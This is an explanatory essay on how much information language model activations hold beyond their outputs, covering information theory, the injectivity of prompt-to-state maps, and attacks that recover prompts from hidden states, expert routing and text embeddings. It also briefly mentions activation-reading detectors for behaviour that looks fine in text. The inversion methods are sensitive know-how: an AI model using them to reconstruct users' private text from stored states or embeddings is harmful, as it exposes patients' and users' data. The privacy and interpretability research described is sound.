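# What a Model's Internal Activations Retain That Its Outputs Discard

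## What is being compared, and how to count it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It converts the text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of processing layers, and then picks the next word or fragment of a word. The lists in between are the model's activations, or hidden states. They are much bigger than the output, and anyone with access to the model's internals can copy them while it runs.

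Researchers want to know what a model's activations contain because the model may have information that never reaches its answer. That matters when nobody can check the answer (the problem of eliciting latent knowledge). A detector that reads activations might also catch bad behaviour that looks fine in the text. How much more the activations contain than the output depends on what counts as the output, and on what it means for an activation to "hold" something.

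### One prompt, from text to token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a prompt, such as "The capital of Austria lies on the river", into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. Common words are kept whole, and rarer ones are split into pieces. If this prompt becomes eight tokens, the model replaces them with eight vectors, one at each position. A vector is a fixed-length list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the vocabulary has 128,256 entries and each vector has 4,096 numbers.

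The vectors then go up through this model's 32 layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier positions, a small network transforms what is at each position, and both add their results to the running vector, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory for all the layers. At the bottom, the vector at the last position encodes little more than the word "river". At the top, it has to support a prediction of what comes after the whole phrase, so the model has presumably brought in Vienna along the way, a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Anthropic paper documents a similar case in Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model counted to five, a technique that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce turned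 up "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the output.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. The result is 128,256 scores, the logits. *Lapras* (2026), a paper on language models for time series, writes out the usual next step:

p = softmax(W h / τ)

Here h is the final activation, W is the matrix, and τ is the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program draws one token from p, say "Danube", appends it to the prompt, and repeats the computation with nine positions.

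"Discarded" has to mean discarded from the output, because the model can still use information that its text leaves out. A standard transformer keeps a cache of vectors computed from the activations at earlier positions, and attention at later positions reads from that cache. Whatever the model worked out at "river" therefore remains available while it writes the rest of the sentence. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in language models, places the loss at sampling, when whatever the final vector represented beyond the chosen word disappears. *Tyler* (2026) similarly describes each reasoning state as passing through a token before it can influence later steps. These accounts are right for a reader who sees only the text but too strong for the model itself.

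Two tools are very common in this field. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether the text is about Austria, from a weighted sum of activation values. In an intervention, researchers overwrite part of an activation while the model runs and check whether the model's behavior changes.

### Counting bits

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. Larger vocabularies raise this limit only slightly; *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) also gets about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000. One activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits, enough room for about 3,860 tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a smaller vector and calls the difference a roughly 2,700-fold bandwidth gap.

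The arithmetic is correct, but it measures storage. Extending it to other things one could save at a single position shows the problem.

| Saved at one position | Calculation | Bits of storage |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen token | log₂ 128,256 | 17 |
| Top 20 logits, with their tokens | 20 × (16 + 17) | about 660 |
| Activation at one layer | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| Full logits | 128,256 × 16 | 2,052,096 |
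| Activations at all 32 layers | 32 × 65,536 | 2,097,152 |

The full logits take up 31 times as much space as the activation they come from, but the model computes them from that activation by a fixed rule, so they cannot contain any information that the activation lacks.

The same reasoning applies to the step from prompt to activation. The prompt about Austria has eight tokens and therefore at most 136 bits. The activation at "river" is a fixed function of those tokens, so it holds at most 136 bits about the prompt, however many bits it occupies. Real text is predictable, which lowers the figure further. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) replaces raw size with a more careful measure of capacity, d_eff × log₂ B, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that carry information and B is the number of values a reader can tell apart in each. With 1,000 such coordinates and 16 distinguishable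 values, the capacity falls from 65,536 bits to 4,000. Even that figure assumes that every combination of values can occur.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a model and, for each text separately, trained a single input vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced texts of up to 1,568 tokens with 99% accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from the model's ability to predict English. The vector itself removed about 4,870 bits of uncertainty on average, around 7% of the bits used to store it, and the figure for strings of random words was similar (about 4,540). An optimiser found these vectors, and the model would not produce them in ordinary reading, so the results show how much a model can recover from a single input vector.

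Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary activations in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They ran 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2-1B, compressed the activations into yes/no units from which a second network could rebuild them, and estimated the units' entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify them. At each layer, the entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at a higher value in deeper layers. This looks like a channel reaching its capacity. The method counts only the information that lossy compression preserves, and it assumes the units are independent, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee, so the shape of the curve is probably more reliable than the exact entropy values.

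### Nothing about the input that the input lacks

The general rule behind these arguments is the data-processing inequality. Write I(T; S) for the mutual information between a property T and a text S: the average drop in uncertainty about T, in bits, from learning S. Then for any function f,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S).

Processing can lose information about T but cannot add any. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, an early language model from Google, with T as a grammatical property such as a word's part of speech. BERT's activations are a function of the sentence, so they contain no more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always give different vectors, the activations also contain no less, because one could in principle recover the exact sentence from them. (The paper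 notes in its footnotes that the proof ignores rounding.) By this measure, looking for syntax in activations is pointless because the answer is known in advance.

Anyone who has trained a probe will find that absurd, and the paper's own experiments show why. On Turkish, a probe trained on BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, compared with 0.23 bits for a probe trained on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In theory BERT's vectors cannot leave more uncertainty, because they determine the word's identity and therefore its fastText vector, but the probe has to learn to identify the word from a limited number of examples.

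By Shannon's measure, a text contains everything that follows from it, however much computation it takes to work out. "The capital of Austria lies on the river" has one right continuation, so by that measure the prompt already contains "Danube". This is true for a reader who knows all of geography and has unlimited time. For everybody else, the model adds something in two ways. Its computation makes facts that are implicit in the input easy to extract, and its weights, the numbers fixed in training, carry geography learned from other texts. An activation is a function of both the prompt and the weights. For a reader who lacks the weights, the inequality only guarantees that the activation holds no more information than the prompt and weights together, which can be much more than the prompt holds alone.

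Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the earlier position along these lines. They measure information for a learner with finite data and imperfect beliefs, and processing can help such a learner. Information can also hurt it. With very few training examples, their probes did worse with BERT's vectors than with no input. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same general point using AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games and no human data. Classical information theory implies that its weights contain almost nothing beyond a short description of the rules and the training method, which is an implausible account of what it learned.

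### Usable information

What is missing is the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put it in by fixing a family V of predictors that the reader may use. Let Hᵥ(Y | X) be the lowest average prediction error, measured as −log₂ of the probability given to the true answer, that any member of V achieves on Y when it sees X. Let Hᵥ(Y) be the same without X. The usable information is the difference:

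Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, it is roughly what a linear probe measures. The predictors in V must be allowed to ignore X, so the quantity is never negative.

A toy example shows how a layer can increase usable information. Let a and b be two fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let y be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Together, a and b determine y, so the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer. A reader restricted to weighted sums of a and b can do no better than guessing, so it has 0 usable bits about y. If the layer adds the product ab, the same reader has 1 usable bit, because the weighted sum a + b − 2ab equals y.

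Xu and colleagues describe this as violating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) seems to describe it better, saying that the inequality still holds for the quantity it concerns and that processing only makes existing information more usable.

Their main illustration is an encrypted message. Decryption is quick with the key, and unlimited computation could recover the plain text even without it, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted version contains everything the original does. For any realistic reader, it contains about zero usable bits, and decrypting it creates them. Finzi and colleagues prove a sharper version for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short key into a long random-looking string. The string has only as much Shannon entropy as the key, but nearly every bit of it is unpredictable to any reader who lacks the key and has a realistic limit on computing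 time.

### Recoverable, readable, used

The encrypted message shows the difference between information being recoverable, readable and used, which people often confuse. Its content is recoverable because some procedure can get it back, however much work it takes. It is not readable, because no simple reader can extract it. Whether it is used depends on who has the message. If somebody swaps it for another, a courier without the key still walks the same route, but the swap changes what the recipient does after decrypting it. Similarly, a model uses information if altering that information inside the model changes what the model does. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, and that only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

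How much the output discards depends on all of this. Almost all of the final activation can be recovered from the full logits. Someone who also has the matrix W has 128,256 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns and can normally solve for the final vector, up to rounding and an overall scale that the model normalises away. This doesn't apply to information that earlier layers held and the last one dropped.

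How much a probe can recover from the top logits depends strongly on how many logits it is given. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as input, whether a certain object was in a picture, then trained linear probes to predict which of eight colours the object was. The probes were right 85% of the time using the best layer's activations, 84% using a few dozen top logits, and 14%, barely above chance, using only the logits for "yes" and "no".

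Sampled text carries even less information. A token carries at most 17 bits, and some of those are noise from random sampling. The information a token gives about the activation equals the entropy of tokens overall minus the average entropy of p, so a higher temperature, which flattens p, generally means more noise. Running the same prompt many times and counting the sampled tokens recovers some of the lost information, since the frequencies approach the probabilities.

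Whether a model counts as using a piece of information also depends on which output is measured. Suppose an intervention erases Vienna from the activations and the probability of "Danube" falls from 95% to 70%. The logits have changed, but the text has not if the program always picks the most likely token. If the program samples tokens randomly, the text changes in some runs. The erased information might also matter only three sentences later, when attention would have retrieved it. A researcher who finds "no effect" has to specify which output they measured and for how many tokens.

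## Recovering the input from hidden states

Researchers first inverted networks that process images. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, recorded its activations at one layer for a given photograph, and searched for an image that would produce the same activations. The search began with random noise and changed the pixels step by step to reduce

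‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

Here Φ₀ is the recorded activation and Φ(x) is the activation of the candidate image x. R(x) penalises images that look unlike photographs, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ wildly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search recovered faithful copies of the photograph from the convolutional layers, which come first and detect local patterns, though the copies grew fuzzier with depth. Images recovered from the last few layers had similar parts in a different arrangement, such as several copies of a flamingo at different positions and sizes. With a much weaker penalty, the search found images that matched the activations very well but barely resembled a photograph.

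In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a second network to predict the photograph from the activations. Training minimised the average pixel error, so where several photographs fitted the same activations, the best prediction was a blurred average of them. These reconstructions kept the colour and rough position of objects even at the last layer, where Mahendran and Vedaldi's had lost both. The earlier method had therefore missed information that was still in the activations. At the last layer, most of that information was in the small scores of classes outside the network's top five guesses.

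But a trained inverter also fills gaps using what it learned in training. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to reconstruct photographs from simple edge-based features computed from greyscale versions, and it often coloured grass and sky correctly. So a good reconstruction can include details that the activations lacked. Text reconstructions are easier to check because a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, and anyone who has the model can run a reconstructed prompt through it and see whether the activations match.

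### Why different prompts get different states

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this is almost surely true of the function from prompts to last-token states, meaning the final-layer activation at a prompt's last position. Write r(s; θ) for the state that prompt s produces in a model with weights θ. Then, with probability one over the random choice of starting weights,

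s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ),

both before training and after any finite number of training steps. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual kind of language model, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.

Two different prompts are very unlikely to produce exactly the same hidden state, because a model receives one of finitely many prompts rather than an arbitrary vector, and its hidden states lie in a space of thousands of dimensions. This may be surprising at first, since several parts of a transformer do merge inputs. Normalisation, for example, gives almost the same result for a vector and for twice that vector. The proof makes the argument about prompts precise in three steps.

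The components of these models are real-analytic, which means that near any point a convergent power series describes them exactly. This includes attention, normalisation (with the small constant that prevents division by zero) and common activation functions such as GELU. Adding, multiplying or chaining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so the final state is a real-analytic function of the weights. Rounding is not real-analytic, and neither is ReLU, an older activation function with a corner at zero.

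The second step considers the squared distance between the states of two different prompts, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². The prompts collide at any weights θ where h is zero. Because h is real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the construction switches off the layers, so that the final state is just that token's input vector plus its position vector. If the last tokens match, it sets an attention head to copy an earlier, differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of measure-zero sets also has measure zero, so the probability that random starting weights make any two prompts collide is zero.

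Training by gradient descent has zero probability of creating collisions, where two different inputs produce the same hidden state. Each step moves the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. To create collisions with positive probability, a step would have to flatten a region of weights that has volume onto a set that has none. The determinant of the step's Jacobian measures how much the step stretches or shrinks space locally. This determinant is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set without volume. Away from that set, the step cannot flatten space. This holds for any choice of training examples.

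Someone can still deliberately build a model in which different inputs produce the same state, for example by giving two tokens identical input vectors. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited digits. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to each layer separately and noted that on hardware the weights lie on a finite grid, where the measure-theoretic argument does not strictly apply. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B can encode only about 3,860 tokens, so some longer sequences must share a state. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that certain distinct sequences produce arbitrarily close last-token states, and low-precision number formats make this worse.

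Nearly all of the sequences in the counting argument are gibberish, however. Whether ordinary text ever collides is a matter for experiment.

### How far apart the states are

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, which took about 5 billion comparisons per model and layer. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The table gives the distance between the closest two prompts.

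| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B), 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Randomly chosen texts rarely resemble each other, so this is a fairly easy test. The same researchers also ran a harder one. They took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. For Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, they compared about 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions.

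The distances in the table grow with depth, probably because the vectors themselves get longer rather than because deeper layers separate prompts better. In Llama and Qwen models, von Strauss found that vector length increases with depth, while the separation between neighbouring prompts stays about level relative to average vector length. In a small GPT-2 model that von Strauss trained from scratch, this relative separation stayed near 0.2 throughout training, with no drift.

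Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and its effect on collisions depends on whether the weights or the activations are rounded. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits, they found no collisions, and the smallest last-layer distance rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 5. Rounding the weights produces a different model, but its activations can still take finely spaced values. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs among the sampled prompts, mostly in deep layers.

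The rounding scheme probably caused these, not a lack of room. Even at 4 bits per number, the activation occupies 16,384 bits, and a 512-token prompt carries at most about 8,700. The scheme spaced its levels evenly across a range set by the largest value in the layer, so if a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, most of the others round to zero and the differences between them are lost. Von Strauss acknowledges that outliers may inflate the step size and that a more careful scheme could reduce the distortion.

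### Getting the prompt back

An injective function has an inverse, but computing that inverse may be infeasible. Nikolaou and colleagues propose an algorithm, SipIt, that makes the computation practical by using the hidden states at every position of the prompt. In a decoder-only model, the state at each position depends only on the token there and those before it, so an attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time.

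Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the secret prompt is "b a c". The first recorded state depends only on the first token. SipIt runs the model on "a", "b" and "c", and finds that the state for "b" matches the recorded one. The second recorded state depends on the first two tokens, and the first is now known, so SipIt tries "b a", "b b" and "b c", and finds that "b a" matches. A third round recovers "c". This takes at most nine trials, whereas there are 27 possible three-token prompts.

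Recovering a prompt of T tokens with a vocabulary of |V| entries takes at most T × |V| trials. GPT-2 has 50,257 vocabulary entries, so a 20-token prompt takes at most 1,005,140 trials, even though there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. The paper describes this as linear time. The number of trials does grow linearly with prompt length, but each trial runs part of the model, which takes more computation as the prompt grows.

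SipIt usually needs far fewer trials than that. It uses the gradient to move a trial input vector for the unknown token towards one that would produce the recorded state, and tries nearby vocabulary entries first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random strings, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds. Hard Prompts, an earlier gradient-based method, recovered none in 6,133 seconds. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position.

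The paper bounds the error SipIt tolerates in the recorded states. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce after the same preceding text. If each recorded state is off by less than Δ/2, the true token is still the closest candidate, so recovery succeeds. Von Strauss proved that, for any finite set of prompts, half the smallest distance between their states is also the exact limit for keeping them distinct, because larger errors can move the two closest states to their midpoint and merge them.

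Everyday rounding errors may be close to this limit. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that switching between two common 16-bit number formats shifts the states of TinyLlama-1.1B by 0.002 at the bottom of the network and 0.92 at the top. In Llama-3.1-8B, the states of the closest two prompts are 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and because SipIt's bound concerns prompts that share all but their last token. Still, SipIt's guarantee may not hold if the states were recorded in one format and SipIt runs in the other. Choosing the closest candidate would probably still work for most tokens, since most candidates are much further apart than the closest two.

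### Other ways to search

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant that shows more about where inversion fails. For each position in a ten-token prompt, they adjusted a free input vector until GPT-2 Small produced nearly the recorded state, then tested the nearest vocabulary entries as candidate tokens, up to a fixed number. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They credit the wider choice of candidates for the improvement, but the extra steps account for a good part of it, since 2,000 steps with the original 2,000 candidates already gave about 84%. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts in a shared set and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 seconds for the most accurate version of the newer method.

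The errors were mostly on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their input vectors lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms have more distinctive vectors and were recovered more reliably, which increases the privacy risk. Słowikowski and Majewski also found that an attacker can tell, without seeing the original input, whether a recovery has worked. When they fed the recovered tokens back through the model, the accumulated mismatch with the recorded states was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

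Longer prompts and larger models are also vulnerable. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) studied services that split a model between machines and send activations from one to the other. With access to the weights, they optimised all the input vectors of a prompt together and looked up the token nearest to each. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with a token-matching F1 score of 86.88 out of 100, where F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original tokens recovered. A second attack, which did not need the weights, trained a translation-style model on pairs of texts and activations and scored 81.6 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. None of the four defences they tried, including added noise and quantization, fully prevented inversion.

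Nikolaou and colleagues argue from results like these that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is handling the user's text and has the same data protection duties. That seems right for states at every position, because an attacker needs only to recover the words, regardless of how the model uses them.

### The last state alone

The theorem is about the last-token state, but these attacks all use the states at every position. With only that state, SipIt has no known prefix to build on and would have to search over whole prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

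Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested how much of a prompt a trained decoder can recover from a language model's final-layer state at the last token. Badger froze the language model and trained the decoder to reproduce the input from that one vector, limiting training to about 24 hours on a modern GPU. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the decoder got 34.8% of tokens right on 16-token texts, 11.2% on 64-token texts and 5.3% on 512-token texts.

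Training the language model barely improved recovery. In Badger's own small transformers, the decoder recovered 5.01% of a 512-token text from a trained model and 4.67% from an untrained one. It also recovered exactly 4.67% from an untrained model with a different architecture, which suggests that it was mostly guessing a common token at every position. The vector could have held more, since when Badger trained the same kind of transformer to reproduce its input instead of predicting the next token, it recovered 43.3% of a 512-token text and 95.4% of a 256-token text.

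Badger concludes that language model embeddings contain little information about their input. This appears to contradict the theorem, but the two results measure different things. In principle the last state still singles out the prompt, apart from the limits of rounding. Badger's decoders had limited training and could extract only a small part of it, so the usable information was low. Next-token prediction gives a model little reason to make a sentence from 400 tokens ago easy to reconstruct from one vector, since attention can look it up at the earlier position. (Pooled embeddings, which stand for a whole text and which other models produce on purpose, are a separate case and come next.)

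### Text from routing choices

Even a small part of the internal state can reveal the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to reconstruct text from a record of which experts the router chose, without access to the activations. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers of 32 experts each, which sends each token through four experts per layer.

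There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so a layer's choice carries at most 15.1 bits and all 24 layers together carry at most 363. The real amount is lower because the router picks some combinations more often than others. Adding up the entropy that Nuriyev and Kulp measured at each layer gives 206 bits, and overlap between layers lowers the total further. Identifying a token from this model's vocabulary takes only 17.6 bits, so the expert choices have more than enough capacity to do it.

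A small network given one token's routing at a time identified 63.1% of tokens. A transformer given the routing for a whole 32-token sequence, and trained on 100 million tokens, identified 91.2%. Some of the improvement presumably comes from the predictability of English, which helps a decoder infer an uncertain word from its neighbours. If errors were independent, 91.2% accuracy per token would mean recovering about one 32-token sequence in twenty perfectly. Errors probably cluster, which would make perfect recoveries more common. Replacing some of the recorded choices with random experts lowered the accuracy but did not prevent reconstruction. The attack needs training data from the same kind of model, and Nuriyev and Kulp did not systematically test it on much longer sequences or with only some of the layers.

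### Does "lossless" mean that the model knows?

Nikolaou and colleagues describe transformers as lossless and take this as a sound foundation for probing. The state contains everything in the prompt, but the theorem does not show that the model can use all of that information, because the theorem already holds before training.

A prompt can be recoverable from a network's hidden state even if the network has learned nothing about the prompt's subject. In a network with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B and random weights, "The capital of Austria lies on the river" almost surely produces a state that no other prompt does. Someone could recover the prompt with SipIt and look up the river in an atlas, but all of the geographical knowledge would come from the atlas. Similarly, the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns files into short fingerprints without understanding their contents. Collisions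 must exist, but nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Suppose a model reads two versions of a program, one with a subtle bug. The theorem implies that the model's hidden states differ between the versions, but this would be true even if its weights were random. The difference could be tiny and have no effect on what the model writes. To show that the model has detected the bug, a researcher would need other evidence, for example that a simple probe trained on some programs finds bugs in new ones, or that removing the difference from the activations changes the model's review of the code.

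Researchers sometimes test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm by finding where its activations encode the algorithm's variables, swapping those values between inputs, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm can match any network if the encoding may be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. One of those assumptions is that the network is lossless, meaning that different inputs give different activations at every layer.

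Because hidden states preserve the input, a powerful decoder can recover the prompt and solve the problem itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model had solved it. This is why controls with untrained networks matter for probes. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that losslessness also weakens the evidence from failure. A failed probe shows only that it could not extract the information with the training data it had, not that the information is missing.

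## Turning a single embedding back into text

Search tools, including those that fetch documents for chatbots, often compare embeddings rather than words. An embedding is a single fixed-length vector representing a whole passage. An encoder, usually a transformer, computes one vector per token and merges them, for example by averaging. It is trained to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Some organisations send only the embeddings to an outside database company and keep the text themselves, because a list of numbers looks safe to share.

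Recovering text from an embedding is harder than recovering it from hidden states. SipIt can confirm a prompt token by token because every position has its own state. With a single embedding, an attacker can't check the first word on its own and has to judge whole texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens. The embedding is large enough to hold the text. Those 32 tokens carry at most 479 bits, and an embedding from GTR-base, a Google encoder common in these experiments, has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each.

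### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, narrowed the search with a method called vec2text, which assumes the attacker can run the encoder on any text but cannot see its internal workings. They embedded 5 million Wikipedia passages, cut to 32 tokens each, and trained two models on the results. The inverter writes a text from an embedding in a single attempt, and the corrector revises that text.

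One target was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The inverter's first guess had the right name but described an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. Vec2text then encoded this guess and compared its vector with the target vector, which gave a cosine similarity of 0.85. The corrector takes the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. Its first revision had the right year and profession and a similarity of 0.99. The second was missing only a comma, and the third matched the target sentence exactly.

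Vec2text works because it re-embeds each guess. Morris and colleagues trained a corrector without the guess's embedding, and it got 4.2% of texts exactly right after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector. The first guess hardly matters. In 20 rounds, vec2text recovered 50.0% of texts starting from random tokens and 51.6% starting from the inverter's guess.

A single chain of corrections can still get stuck, so the full method adds beam search, which keeps several versions at once. With a beam width of eight, the corrector generates eight revisions of each of eight versions, and vec2text keeps the eight whose embeddings are closest to the target.

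Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main test in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. The table gives the share of 32-token Wikipedia texts that vec2text recovered exactly from GTR-base embeddings.

| Procedure | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 0% | 0% |
| 1 correction | 0% | 1.0% |
| 20 corrections | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| 50 corrections | 40.6% | 59.1% |
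| 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The exact wording was recoverable from the embedding, but only by someone who could run the encoder many times. The one-shot inverter's results alone would have suggested that the wording was lost. The replication used the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released, so it confirms that those models perform as described but doesn't show that others could train equally good ones.

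### What counts as recovered

Exact match is the strictest score. BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how many short word sequences two texts share, so it gives partial credit and depends on word order, which token F1 ignores. Researchers also compare meaning, either by measuring the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings or by asking a language model to judge.

Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on 32-token extracts from hospital notes, in which other researchers had replaced the removed patient names with fake ones. It recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly, but 89% of the full names. The one-shot inverter recovered 11% of the names. For a patient, the rate of name recovery is closer to the real risk than the rate of exact matches. Some of the inexact reconstructions also revealed medical details. One changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson" but still described an intubated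 infant.

Softer scores can overstate a reconstruction's accuracy. One that turned "no sign of cancer" into "sign of cancer" would score very well on token overlap and probably on embedding similarity too. For sensitive text, it makes sense to count correctly recovered names, numbers and diagnoses separately.

### Length, subject and noise

Inverters work best at the length they were trained on. Morris and colleagues also trained vec2text on embeddings from an OpenAI encoder, using one model for texts of up to 32 tokens and another for texts of up to 128. The 32-token model recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts exactly, but they never released it. When Seputis and colleagues used the 128-token model on 32-token texts, it recovered 4.8% exactly. On texts averaging 81 tokens, both teams got about 8% exact matches, with a token F1 of 84.

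Results on new subjects were mixed. Seputis and colleagues matched the original BLEU score of 95 on short questions from Quora, but scored 9 on biomedical abstracts, compared with 23 originally. They suspect that the original tests used other versions of the model and, for some datasets, as few as 90 texts. The abstracts were also eight times as long as the questions, so these scores don't separate the effect of subject from the effect of length.

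Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained vec2text for newer commercial encoders, using only texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly (ignoring capitals), 24.5% of general instructions, 14.4% of Wikipedia passages and 9.8% of code snippets. They allowed only five corrections and no beam search, so an attacker who used more of either would probably do better. Recovery from the older GTR-base embeddings was lower in every category, at 14.8% for the health instructions, which suggests that newer encoders are not necessarily safer.

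Adding random noise to stored embeddings appeared to protect the text with little loss of search quality. In the original tests, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number cut vec2text's BLEU score from 80 to 10, while a standard measure of search quality fell only from 0.302 to 0.296. Ten times as much noise also ruined search. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern.

The geometry helps explain this. Across 768 numbers, the noise has a length of about 0.28, so a vector of length 1 keeps a cosine similarity of roughly 0.96 to its original. That is close enough to find the right document, because the coarse direction of the vector preserves the text's topic. But much of the exact wording depends on smaller differences. In the Nabo Gass example, the last two corrections took place between similarities of 0.99 and 1.00, and noise of this size swamps such differences.

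Seputis and colleagues also tried rounding each number to 8 bits. Search quality barely changed, but on one dataset BLEU fell from 59 to 19. That drop is puzzlingly large. Unless a few numbers are much larger than the rest, 8-bit rounding moves a vector of length 1 by only about 0.01, whereas noise that moved it by 0.028 had lowered vec2text's BLEU score by just a tenth. Something in the implementation may have contributed. Seputis and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train an inverter on rounded embeddings.

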